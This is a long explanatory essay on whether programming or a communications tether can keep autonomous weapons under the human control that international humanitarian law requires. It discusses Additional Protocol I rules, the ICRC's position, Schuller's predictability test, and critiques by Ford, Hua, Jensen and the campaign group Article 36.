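# Can programming or a tether keep autonomous weapons under the human control that the law of war requires?

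## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does the law of war ask of its user?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Navies have used a simple kind, the sea mine, for more than a century. Newer kinds include small aircraft that circle over an area until their sensors detect a target. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to all of these weapons, as it does to rifles and artillery.

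Suppose a commander learns that enemy air-defence radars are moving about a valley. At noon the commander launches a weapon that will circle the valley for two hours and attack any radar whose signal matches a stored pattern. At one o'clock it strikes a radar. The commander never saw that radar, did not know where it would stop, and could not know who would be standing beside it. The commander must still comply with IHL rules about what the target was and how much danger the strike posed to civilians. Because nobody intervenes after the launch, the commander has to judge both matters beforehand.

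### Sensor, target profile and trigger

States have not agreed on a definition of these weapons, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Their own definition is much the same as the one above. Diplomats often speak of "lethal" autonomous weapons, but Boulanin and colleagues omit the adjective because lethality depends on how people use a weapon, and a strike can do harm without killing anyone.

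The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold IHL, also defines the category by the selection and engagement of targets. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first issued in October 2025, describes what happens after activation. A sensor measures something around it, such as heat, movement, shape, weight, sound or an electromagnetic signal. Software, or a plain mechanical fuse, compares the measurement with a target profile, and a match triggers the strike. The profile is a generalised description of the kind of thing the user wants to hit, such as the infrared signature of a type of tank.

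The profile describes a type, not an individual, and can contain only what a sensor can measure, which excludes legal status. For example, the profile of an anti-vehicle mine that responds to weight is "anything heavier than a set load", which fits a bus full of passengers as well as a troop carrier. The ICRC names four separate conditions for hitting the right target: the profile has to fit the legal definition of a military target, the sensor has to detect the relevant features accurately, the software or fuse has to work reliably, and the munition has to land where it should. More accurate aim helps only with the last. A weapon can land within a metre of its aim point and still destroy the wrong truck if its profile also fits trucks that aren't military targets.

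Nothing in this mechanism requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC treats contact-detonated mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It puts several more complex weapons in the same category:

- sensor-fused munitions, which detect a vehicle and fire at it
- some loitering munitions, the circling aircraft of the radar case
- close-in weapon systems, such as the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against missiles
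- active protection systems, which intercept rockets aimed at an armoured vehicle

Newer designs may use machine learning to do the matching, which makes a match harder to predict or explain. States regulated the oldest of these weapons as early as 1907, when a Hague convention required certain naval contact mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

Some related technologies fall outside the definition. A mine that a soldier detonates by command is not autonomous, because a person picks the moment. A missile that steers itself to a target somebody has already chosen is not autonomous either. The ICRC also leaves out decision-support software, which recommends targets to an officer but applies no force itself.

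### Who can approve a strike, and who can stop it

Military writers call a human "in the loop" when the weapon's sensors can find and track a target but the weapon cannot fire until a person approves the strike. A human "on the loop" watches the weapon work and can stop it, but does not need to approve each strike. When nobody can do either, as with a buried mine, the human is "out of the loop". The first two arrangements can look alike on an operator's screen, but they have different results if the operator does nothing, whether because of distraction, a lost radio link or lack of time. A weapon that needs approval will not strike, while one that needs only supervision will go ahead.

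A weapon that waits for human approval of every strike is therefore not autonomous in the sense used here, but one that a human only supervises is. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, by default, it needs no human input to select or strike a target, even if a human can supervise and override it. Some weapons have an autonomous mode that the crew can switch on and off, so the same weapon can be autonomous at some times and not at others. Almost all autonomous weapons now in service have operators who supervise them in real time, according to the ICRC, though armed forces have used mines with far less restraint.

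Writers often explain the loop with a cycle that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised to describe combat. A fighter observes what is happening, orients by fitting the observations to what he or she already knows, decides what to do, and acts. The fighter then observes the result, and the cycle starts again. A gunner who fires at a tank in plain view goes through all four steps within seconds.

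The radar case contains two such cycles. In the first, the commander reads the intelligence reports, judges that the radars belong to an air-defence unit and that few people live in the valley, decides to attack, and activates the weapon at noon. The second cycle then runs inside the weapon for up to two hours. Its sensor picks up a signal, its software compares the signal with the profile, a match selects the target, and the weapon dives. Selecting the target is a decision only in a loose sense, because the software applies a rule that people wrote or trained beforehand. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to carry out the attack. The commander does, however, give up observing the valley after activation. If a refugee column enters at half past twelve, it has no effect on the strike unless the sensor can detect it and the software has an instruction that covers it, or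 a supervisor sees it in time.

### Where the rules come from

Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies mainly to wars between states. It had 174 parties in June 2024, according to a United Nations report. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the Protocol but never ratified it. India and Israel are not parties either.

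Customary law closes most of that gap. It consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as binding, and it binds states that have not joined the treaty. *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts, 2005) sets out the conclusions of a large ICRC study of state practice, which found almost all the rules below to be custom in both civil wars and wars between states. But states did not negotiate the list's wording, so a government can accept that a rule is custom and still dispute how the list phrases it.

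| Rule | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from combatants | Articles 48 and 51(2) | 1 |
| Distinguish civilian objects from military objectives | Articles 48 and 52 | 7–10 |
| Launch no indiscriminate attack | Article 51(4) | 11–12 |
| Use no weapon that is indiscriminate by nature | Article 51(4)(b) and (c), in substance | 71 |
| Cause no excessive civilian harm (proportionality) | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 |
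| Take precautions in attack | Article 57 | 15–21 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Spare those who surrender or whom wounds have disabled | Article 41 | 47 |
| Never fight on the basis that no one will survive | Article 40 | 46 |
| Review new weapons | Article 36 | none listed |

Weapon review is the exception. It has no heading among the 161 rules in the ICRC's *List of customary rules of international humanitarian law* (2005).

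Many of these rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". These rules therefore also cover a gun that only shoots down incoming missiles. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates the weapon or when it strikes.

### Distinction: the target's status when the weapon strikes

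The principle of distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". This is a problem for a weapon that strikes an hour after its activation, because the circumstances may have changed by then.

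A warship is a military objective by nature, and so, in general, are tanks, fighter jets and military radars. Their contribution to the enemy's war effort changes little from hour to hour, and few civilian objects closely resemble them. A house becomes a military objective by use when soldiers fire from its windows. Once they leave for good, it is ordinarily a civilian object again, though its appearance and heat signature may not have changed. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a house, school or place of worship is not serving a military purpose.

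A target profile can describe a class of warship fairly well, but it can't easily describe "a house from which soldiers are firing now". In an example from the ICRC, a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over would also fit similar trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting. The ICRC concludes that the risk of striking a civilian object is lowest when users confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The second test applies even to these objects, because a rusting tank in a scrapyard may match the profile perfectly although destroying it would bring no military advantage.

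People change status faster than objects do. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. Article 41 protects combatants once they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), which means they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

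Surrender has no agreed signal. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle may also produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it. A user can hardly plead that the weapon could not tell the difference, because Article 41 of the Protocol protects a person who "should be recognized" as out of the fight as well as one whom the attacker does recognise. For such reasons, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. That is a judgement about what sensors and profiles can do, and no article of the Protocol forbids autonomous weapons by name.

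### Proportionality and precautions

Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, and the Protocol gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that destroying the radar would justify a risk to two farm workers but not to forty people queuing at a well. The radar emits the same signal in both places, and a target profile built from radar signals does not include the queue. The commander therefore has to work out before noon how likely a crowd is at every spot where a radar might stop.

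Article 57 turns this foresight into specific duties. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack they expect to be disproportionate. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

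One duty continues after launch. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Henckaerts states the customary rule slightly more softly, as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. A commander who cannot see the target area will not learn that the attack should stop, and one who cannot recall the weapon has no feasible way to stop it. But the ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed, and that the rules may in that case require the other weapon.

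### Indiscriminate weapons and weapon review

IHL also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, however a commander plans to use them. A weapon falls in this category if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. The ICRC includes weapons so opaque that nobody can understand, predict or explain what they will do, and thinks this probably describes weapons whose machine-learning software keeps changing after activation. States have not settled the point. Bruun and colleagues report broad agreement that unpredictability makes compliance harder, but continuing debate over whether it can be a ground for prohibition, because much depends on where and how people use the weapon.

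A weapon that passes this test can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC gives the example of a system that recognises a certain type of troop carrier. Activating it where the user should expect civilian vehicles to set it off would be unlawful, although using it on a stretch of front empty of civilians might be lawful.

Article 36 requires states to review the weapon itself much earlier. When studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, a state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewers therefore have to know how the weapon will behave in its normal or expected conditions of use. The ICRC holds that the state must review the weapon again if later software changes alter how it selects or engages targets.

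The commander still has duties after a weapon passes review. In the ICRC's view, the commander must be satisfied when the weapon is activated that every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period of operation. In the valley, that means every radar, every farm track and both hours. The ICRC considers this assessment possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time. The articles do not prescribe how to divide tasks between person and machine, and Boulanin and colleagues found no general answer in IHL on what type and degree of human involvement compliance requires.

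## What did the Stockton Center project say about control?

In March 2016 Alan Schuller, a lieutenant colonel in the US Marine Corps, told an ICRC meeting of experts and representatives of 20 states that people can control an autonomous weapon without acting close to the time of its strike. Schuller said it is enough that they can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. The ICRC published Schuller's summary of the talk in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), its record of the meeting.

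### The project and its publications

Schuller was speaking about a year-long project at the Stockton Center for the Study of International Law, a research institute at the US Naval War College. The project was meant to connect IHL with the technology and military uses of autonomous weapons. After it was complete, Schuller wrote in Just Security's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill* that a team of serving officers and civilian professors had carried it out.

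According to the talk, the project would produce an objective report for researchers, policymakers and practitioners. No public report under the project's name has been found, so readers have to piece the argument together from the talk, the essay and law-review articles by members of the center. Schuller's main article, *At the Crossroads of Control*, appeared in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2017, and Schuller's *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019) opens with a summary of it.

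Christopher Ford, an Army lawyer, researched *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017) while he was a military professor at the center. In it, he thanks Schuller, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Navy's autonomy laboratories, the UN's disarmament research institute and Human Rights Watch, which had published a case for banning such weapons. Both officers wrote in a personal capacity, so their argument is not Navy or Pentagon policy.

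### From the decision to kill to the control tether

Schuller's argument starts from the duty to judge whether a use of force in war is lawful. Schuller holds that only a human can make that judgment, so the decision to kill is "without question a human's burden".

When a soldier uses a bayonet, it is easy to see who made the decision to kill. Torpedoes and cruise missiles put more distance between the person and the death, but a person still clearly made the choice. Schuller rejects some commentators' claim that the machine decides when a weapon finds its own targets. People gave the weapon a goal and some latitude in reaching it, and software no more cares about its goal than a sewing machine cares about the clothes. E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) rests on the same idea. Under these principles, even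 a self-learning weapon can only follow its programming, and it is a mistake to speak of delegating legal or moral responsibility to it.

Schuller uses the term "functional delegation" to explain why it makes sense to warn people against delegating the decision to kill to a machine, even if machines never decide anything. People delegate in this sense when they field a weapon whose killing they cannot predict. They abandon their own duty to decide who dies, but the machine gains no power to decide, so nobody decides on the resulting death. Schuller considers such a weapon unlawful in itself because it would be indiscriminate. This goes further than states have so far agreed to go.

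To explain how this could happen, Schuller looks at which parts of Boyd's cycle (observe, orient, decide, act) people have handed over to the machine. Schuller thinks it futile to look for a line between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons, or to object to every weapon that selects and engages targets. If a person gives a machine a narrowly defined target and the machine hits exactly that, the person selected the target. Schuller sorts the parts handed over into two kinds, capabilities and authorities. Capabilities are physical: the vehicle, its sensors, its munitions, its ability to loiter. Authorities are in the software and determine what the weapon may do, from following fixed rules to learning during the mission. The combination matters more than the total handed over. A weapon that loiters for a week but may strike only one known ship could be quite predictable, and so could one that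 learns but flies for only ten minutes.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, draws on Schuller's 2017 article to identify which steps in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting raise the problem of control. Armies have long used machines to observe, without much legal controversy, and to deliver force against targets that people had chosen. The link between a human decision and a death weakens when software also orients and decides, because those steps call for discretion. A commander who orients weighs intelligence reports, tactical consequences and much else that is hard to write down as a rule.

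Schuller's standard is that a weapon must be reasonably predictable, and most IHL requirements also use a standard of reasonableness. A lower standard would let people escape their duties by blaming computers for violations, while a higher one would be too demanding, given how complex software is and how confusing battles are. The standard applies only to behaviour that affects compliance, so designers may let a weapon learn freely in other respects. It isn't always obvious which behaviour affects compliance. In the discussion at Versoix, one speaker described a ground robot with strict limits on what it could attack and complete freedom over its route. The robot could drive through a village and cause civilian damage on the way to a lawful target, so its route needs limits too.

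If prediction is what counts, it need not matter how long before the strike a human last acted. Schuller keeps the human decision but argues that IHL does not require human input close to the moment of force. Eric Talbot Jensen, a US law professor, goes further and argues that the law requires no human judgement at all.

There is also a military reason for allowing this. Schuller imagines a swarm of unmanned craft attacking an American aircraft carrier and its escorts, and warns that the battle could be over before a commander had approved fire against each one. That is a good reason not to require approval for every shot, but a weaker one for letting weapons roam for weeks without contact, because the crew of a ship under attack can activate its defences minutes before they fire and watch them work.

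At this point in the talk, Schuller said that people could avoid functional delegation "by means of carefully tailored computer programming or a control tether". The talk doesn't define the tether, and Schuller offered the two as examples, but both fit the argument because either can make prediction easier. Programmed limits reduce what can happen after activation, so that a forecast made beforehand covers it. A tether shortens the period that the forecast has to cover. If operators can check on a weapon every six hours (an invented figure) and stop it, they need to predict only the next six hours each time. Schuller said "or", and so treats careful programming as sufficient in some cases, without any link to the weapon.

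### The mine and the submarine

In the Just Security essay, Schuller applies the argument to current and future anti-tank mines. An anti-tank mine may lie in the ground for a long time before a vehicle sets it off, and the soldier who laid it may be far away by then. Yet such mines are not indiscriminate by nature. If IHL permits that delay, Schuller reasons, it cannot contain a blanket rule that somebody must act shortly before each strike. Schuller adds that a future mine that learned to identify military vehicles more reliably might comply with IHL better than today's mines do.

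The mine shows that a long delay can be lawful, but also that predicting compliance with the law of war takes more than knowing how the weapon works. A soldier can predict almost perfectly what will trigger the mine, such as any vehicle above a set weight. Whether its use will comply also depends on who drives down that road in the coming months. A mine on a track that only the enemy army uses may pass Schuller's test in the first week and fail it in the tenth because families have begun to flee that way.

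The other weapon is an imaginary uncrewed submarine. It has permission to attack hostile warships after days, weeks or even months without human contact, and its programmers have set it to teach itself to identify potential targets more accurately. Schuller says the thin link between human decision and lethal action "gives us pause", but he does not call the weapon unlawful.

When a submarine can learn, patrol for months and attack without asking, the software that picks out a ship in the third month is no longer the software that anyone tested. It may well have become more accurate, as its designers hoped, but nobody ashore can check while the submarine is out of contact. Removing any one of the three powers would reduce the problem. If the submarine couldn't learn, engineers could test its recognition software in port and expect the same software to be running three months later. On a shorter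 patrol, the submarine and the war around it would have less time to change. Without permission to attack, the submarine would only be a scout.

Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency explained the same difficulty in technical terms at the Versoix meeting. Every autonomous system has a model of the surroundings it is meant to work in, whether engineers wrote it as equations or a learning program built it from data. Hagström calls this the system's design space. An autopilot can handle a gust that nobody foresaw in detail, because its model includes gusts. Outside the design space, the system's response is "unpredictable by definition". A longer patrol gives the submarine more chances to encounter something its model leaves out, and an enemy has good reason to create such situations.

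Careful programming could keep the submarine within Schuller's test. Its designers could let it learn about navigation but fix how it recognises warships, or they could confine it to one stretch of sea and set a date when its permission to attack expires. A tether would require the submarine to make contact before attacking, which could reveal its position. Each of these measures takes away some of the endurance, adaptability or stealth that made the submarine attractive. Schuller acknowledges a trade-off of this kind in the 2019 article, which describes AI's capacity for "completely unpredictable decisions" at speeds no human can match as one of its military advantages. A weapon can have this advantage and still meet the legal test only if its unpredictable decisions are about how it carries out its task, and never about what it attacks or whom it endangers.

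### The person who makes the prediction

A prediction about how a weapon will behave helps control it only if the person who activates the weapon knows of it. An engineer may know that a weapon performs badly over snow, but that doesn't help if the officer who activates it in January has never heard of the problem. Ford's article treats control as dependent on people and equipment as well as on the weapon. Its section on control covers the idea of meaningful human control, the mechanisms by which people exercise control, and two "control predicates", or preconditions: the operator's skill and an effective interface. It then discusses control through effects, space and time. A commander attacking the radars in the valley could use all three by choosing a smaller warhead, drawing a boundary around the valley and ending the flight after two hours.

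Both preconditions directly affect whether Schuller's test can be met. An unskilled operator cannot use the weapon's test results to predict how it will behave in a particular valley on a particular day. With a poor interface, even a skilled operator may not know that the weapon has drifted towards a village or is treating a tractor as a possible target.

Ford's example of the problem is Aegis, a warship combat system that can engage threats automatically or leave the final choice to an operator. Even when the operator makes that choice, the system has picked out the target and supplied all the data the operator relies on. Ford wonders whether such an operator adds anything or is "just pressing a button". The example suggests that a human click does not prove control, which supports Schuller. But it also raises a problem for Schuller's alternative, a tether, because a link to the weapon gives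 a person little control if that person sees only the weapon's conclusions.

Ford's general view of the law is much the same as Schuller's. Ford argues that whether an "autonomy-enabled weapon" complies with IHL depends on the system and how people use it, and that the existing rules can ensure that most types operate lawfully.

### Is prediction the same as control?

On its face, Schuller's test leaves something out, because prediction by itself is a kind of knowledge and doesn't give anyone control. People can predict the tides without controlling them, and a general may have excellent grounds for predicting that an allied army will obey the law of war without having authority over any of its soldiers.

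Schuller's position can fill this gap, because the user of an autonomous weapon not only predicts its behaviour but also decides whether to activate it, where, and within what limits. Being able to predict the weapon's behaviour makes that choice a decision about the deaths that follow. An archer cannot steer an arrow after releasing it, but we readily say that the archer controlled the shot, because the archer knew roughly where the arrow would go and could have chosen not to release it. An archer who shoots blindfolded in a crowded street performs the same physical act but no longer decides who gets hurt.

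On this reading, control consists of an informed choice and the power to have chosen otherwise, both before activation. This is a weakness on long missions. Little can change during the second or two that an arrow is in flight, but a ceasefire may begin or a crew may surrender while the submarine is on patrol. Without a link, a person who foresaw this possibility in port can do nothing about it later. Schuller could reply that such a patrol fails the test because nobody can reasonably predict compliance across months in which the facts may change. That seems right, but it makes the test much stricter for long missions than the remark about human input and timing would suggest.

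Schuller is also not quite consistent about what people have to predict. In the essay they must predict the weapon's effects, meaning the death and destruction it will cause, but in the talk they must predict whether it will comply with IHL. A weapon's effects can be predictable and still unlawful. Someone who launches a weapon that reliably strikes a crowded market has decided to kill the people there and committed a crime, but has not functionally delegated the decision or lost control of the weapon. The argument is clearer with the two tasks separated. Predicting the effects shows that a human made the decision, and comparing those effects with the law shows whether the decision was lawful.

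Another difficulty is how detailed the prediction must be. Schuller requires only that a user can foresee "the target or class of targets". At the same meeting Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford, described a commander who sends a combination of weapons to suppress air defences in an area. The commander knows where the weapons will strike but cannot know which targets they will destroy. Roff concluded that human control over the actual choice of targets could disappear in such an operation, even if no single weapon in it counted as autonomous. In this case Schuller could say that the commander chose the class of targets, and that each radar belongs to it.

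Schuller has the stronger argument on distinction, because one enemy radar is as lawful a target as another. Proportionality is harder, because the commander must predict both the class and the surroundings of every possible target. That comes close to the detailed knowledge that Roff found missing.

Philosophers have raised a different objection. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) sets out an argument for a ban, drawing on work by Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey. The argument is that an unsupervised weapon in an unstructured environment is not under meaningful human control, because it cannot track the reasoning that the law requires about necessity, distinction and proportionality, or adapt when morally relevant facts change. The paper does support Schuller in one respect, since one of its requirements for meaningful human control is that operators know a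 system is reliable and suited to its context.

Schuller would answer that the reasoning is the human's job, and that reviewers should care more about a weapon's effects than about the process inside it. But sometimes a weapon's effects are lawful only because of where it is used. Suppose a weapon's target profile fits any large ship, and its user activates it in waters that merchant shipping has abandoned. The user may reasonably predict that it will hit only warships, because other ships are unlikely to be there, but it would also attack a stray ferry. Many autonomous weapons now in use also benefit from their surroundings, since armed forces generally use them against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. The ICRC (2026) warns that armed forces are loosening these limits on targets and locations. Under Schuller's test, a good record at sea would not justify any prediction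 about a weapon's effects in a town.

### How much predictability is reasonable?

Neither the talk nor the essay contains a number. Schuller narrows the range a little in a 2019 article, writing that the performance standard for a weapon with AI should lie somewhere between human performance and perfection, and that policymakers and lawyers should decide together what is objectively reasonable. Much of the article concerns whether designers can turn such standards into numbers.

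Schuller does not say whether "reasonably certain" applies to a single launch or to a whole campaign, and an example with invented numbers shows why the choice is difficult. Suppose tests indicate that the radar-hunting weapon strikes something other than a radar 2 times in 100, and that an error in one strike does not affect the next. Before any single launch, the commander can be 98% confident that the weapon will hit a radar. If the commander launches 50 of them over a campaign and each strikes once, the chance that all 50 hit radars is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so at least one wrong strike is more likely than not. "Reasonably certain" therefore fits the single launch fairly well but not the campaign.

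The 2% figure would also count every mistaken strike equally, whether the weapon hit a rock or a school bus. IHL doesn't treat every mistaken strike as a violation, because it judges attackers by what they could reasonably have known. But a commander who knows the error rate can foresee errors, and so has to include them in the expected civilian harm.

Some tasks may have no dependable error rate. When a participant at Versoix asked how anyone could realistically assess predictability in tests, a speaker cited the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had to tell civilians from combatants in a split second. The speaker conceded that a machine's behaviour may never be predictable in such moments. A machine might not have to handle them as a Marine does, since it could wait longer for signs of hostility before firing, and programmers could restrict its tasks. Schuller's standard does not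 have to be exact to be useful here. Sending a weapon to pick out fighters in a street in Fallujah would be unlawful if nobody could say how it would behave there.

### Hua's demand for optimal predictability

Hua, a lawyer and research affiliate at Cambridge, accepts Schuller's basic test and agrees that a weapon that passes it needs no further human control during its deployment. Hua is more sceptical of control than Schuller, and argues that a general rule that a person must approve each attack, or must always be able to override the weapon, might deprive armies of a tool that could one day reduce civilian deaths.

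The hope rests on machine learning. One of Hua's examples is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and soon far surpassed human players. Such programs find solutions that people would not think of, which makes them hard to predict and explain. Go also illustrates a distinction on which Schuller relies. People cannot foresee the program's next move, but they know it will be legal, because the rules of Go are complete and a computer can check them instantly. A weapon might surprise its user in the same harmless way if a computer could check proportionality as it checks a move in Go, but so far nobody has written the law of war in a form that would allow this.

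Hua finds Schuller's theory incomplete in two respects. First, Hua wants Schuller's proposed design-stage precautions to deal better with unpredictability in how the weapon interacts with its human controller and its surroundings. A learning weapon might change so that an instruction no longer has the result its operator expects. Those who share Schuller's view can partly answer this with Ford's preconditions, since skilled operators with a good interface are more likely to notice when this happens. But an operator's training goes out of date if the weapon keeps changing after the course has ended.

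The second criticism is that reasonable predictability could become too low a standard. Programmers can set many learning systems to maximise the probability of reaching a goal, and the goal could one day be to minimise civilian harm. Hua argues that the principle of military necessity would then require designers to program the weapon for an optimal level of predictable compliance.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the radar-hunting weapon has two settings. Both destroy the same number of radars, but one makes two wrong strikes in 100 and the other makes one. If up to three wrong strikes in 100 would be reasonable, Schuller's test lets the commander use either setting, while Hua's standard requires the better one. Hua is surely right about the result. Schuller could agree with it and still defend the test, because Article 57 already obliges attackers to take feasible precautions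 to minimise civilian harm, and the safer setting is no less effective. Reasonable predictability would then be the test only of whether a human is in control, and what that human must choose would fall under the duty of precaution.

The harder case is a setting that halves the errors but misses a third of the radars. No program can find the optimum until someone has decided how many missed radars one avoided mistake is worth. A weapon set only to maximise its chance of compliance would do best by never firing. Hua ties optimal predictability to feasibility as well as to necessity, and IHL measures feasibility partly by military considerations. A person therefore has to weigh missed radars against mistakes before activation, for targets that nobody has yet seen.

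## Does the law require human control, or only lawful results?

Schuller and Hua both assume that a person must judge whether an attack is lawful, but they disagree about how good a forecast the person needs to make that judgement. Other lawyers dispute that a person must make it. No IHL treaty contains the phrase "human control", so both sides must argue from rules that diplomats wrote with human soldiers in mind.

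Suppose the aircraft circling over the valley could recognise both a radar and the people near it, and could assess the danger to them as well as a careful officer would. An army could leave each decision to strike to the aircraft if IHL requires only lawful results, but not if IHL requires human judgement, however good the aircraft's record.

### "Those who plan or decide upon an attack"

The ICRC bases its case on whom the rules bind. States and armed groups can obey the law only through the people who act for them. Article 57(2)(a), which contains most of the duties of precaution, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful, remain accountable for that determination, and cannot delegate it to a machine. Machines may carry out technical tasks, such as matching a shape to a profile, but a person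 must still judge whether the object is a military objective and whether the machine does its task well enough for the attack to be lawful.

In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base during a war. The thief remains protected from attack if the motive is personal gain, but loses that protection if the aim is to help the other side, because the theft then counts as direct participation in hostilities. The two thefts may look identical to a sensor, but also to a human sentry, so the example is better evidence that the law depends on context than that only a human may assess that context.

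The treaty text partly supports the ICRC. Within Article 57, only paragraph 2(a) names the people who must act. Under Article 57(1), "constant care shall be taken" to spare civilians, and under Article 57(2)(b) an unlawful attack "shall be cancelled or suspended", but neither provision specifies by whom. Article 48 places the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants on "the Parties to the conflict". An army could in principle meet these duties with a machine that reliably took the care or called off the attack. The ICRC's best evidence is Article 57(2)(a)(iii), which requires planners to "refrain from deciding to launch" an attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Whoever decides to launch therefore needs some expectation of the harm beforehand.

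Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) shows that the drafting history does not settle whether the law requires human control. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland complained that the words "those who plan or decide" might burden junior officers with duties that belonged to the high command. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden made similar statements. Most delegations wanted a single provision to cover every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. The delegates were arguing about which ranks should bear these duties. They assumed that people would plan and decide, so they had no reason to ask whether the law should require it.

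### An analysis that a machine might perform

Jensen and the ICRC draw opposite conclusions from Article 57. Jensen reads it as requiring an analysis, no matter who or what performs it. Jensen accepts that machines currently lack humanlike judgement, but finds no paragraph that would stop an army from using a future machine that did the analysis at least as well as people do.

Most IHL rules apply equally to swords, bombers and robots. Lawyers assess proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done, and Jensen cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki's view that this standard could be adapted to machines. Artillery shells are lawful even though nobody can recall them, so the duty to call off an unlawful attack does not rule out an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall. But Jensen holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend its own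 attack, using evidence it receives or gathers itself. Weapon reviewers would have to check for this ability, and a state could not field a weapon that lacked it.

Jensen's standard is the best possible application of the law, which may be better than humans can achieve. The US government has taken a similar position. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the Department of Defense, said in 2019 that law-of-war treaties "do not seek to enhance 'human control' as such". Ney thought human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but should not become an end in itself.

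Jensen also quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who identifies a serious difficulty. A learning system needs examples labeled with the right answers, but the terms of IHL are imprecise, perhaps on purpose, because imprecision leaves room for context and lets commanders defend a decision later by appealing to their experience. Engineers can label thousands of pictures "radar" or "tractor" and test a weapon against them, but there is no agreed set of answers for how much danger to farm workers an attack on one radar justifies. Jensen treats this as a technical and conceptual limitation, not a legal obstacle, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the treaty already bans such a machine. But Jensen also relies on weapon review to keep unlawful machines out of service, and reviewers cannot confirm that a machine weighs proportionality correctly without something to check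 its answers against.

Under both readings, the duties rest on people. To show that autonomous weapons leave no gap in accountability, Jensen interprets "those who plan or decide" broadly, to include commanders at every level who send the weapon into battle and the people who research, produce, review and approve it. The remaining dispute is whether those people may rely on a machine's assessment of a target that none of them has considered.

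Article 57 does not answer that question. Commanders have always relied on scouts and instruments, but a scout is bound by the law and can go to prison for breaking it. The dispute matters little in practice for a weapon that only compares signals with a profile, because such a weapon does not assess proportionality. In a passage quoted in Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), even Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers who oppose a ban, accept that for the immediate future people will make the proportionality decision, whether by launching the weapon, programming it or revising its instructions remotely.

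### Meaningful human control over each attack

The campaign group Article 36, named after the Protocol's rule on weapon review, wants meaningful human control over individual attacks. The focus on individual attacks matters because the Protocol's rules on proportionality and precautions apply to each one. If one activation leads to dozens of strikes over three months, the commander has made one legal judgement where the rules seem to require many.

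Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Heather Roff set out two premises for the idea in 2016, writing for delegates to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. The first, as Jensen quotes it, is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer signals to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control.

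These premises rule out two extremes but leave open how much control is enough. One commander sets the rules of engagement, another orders a particular attack, and a soldier carries it out. The US law professor Rebecca Crootof observes that each exercises a different kind of control, and that there is no agreement on the level at which it must be present. Several states have called the concept vague and subjective.

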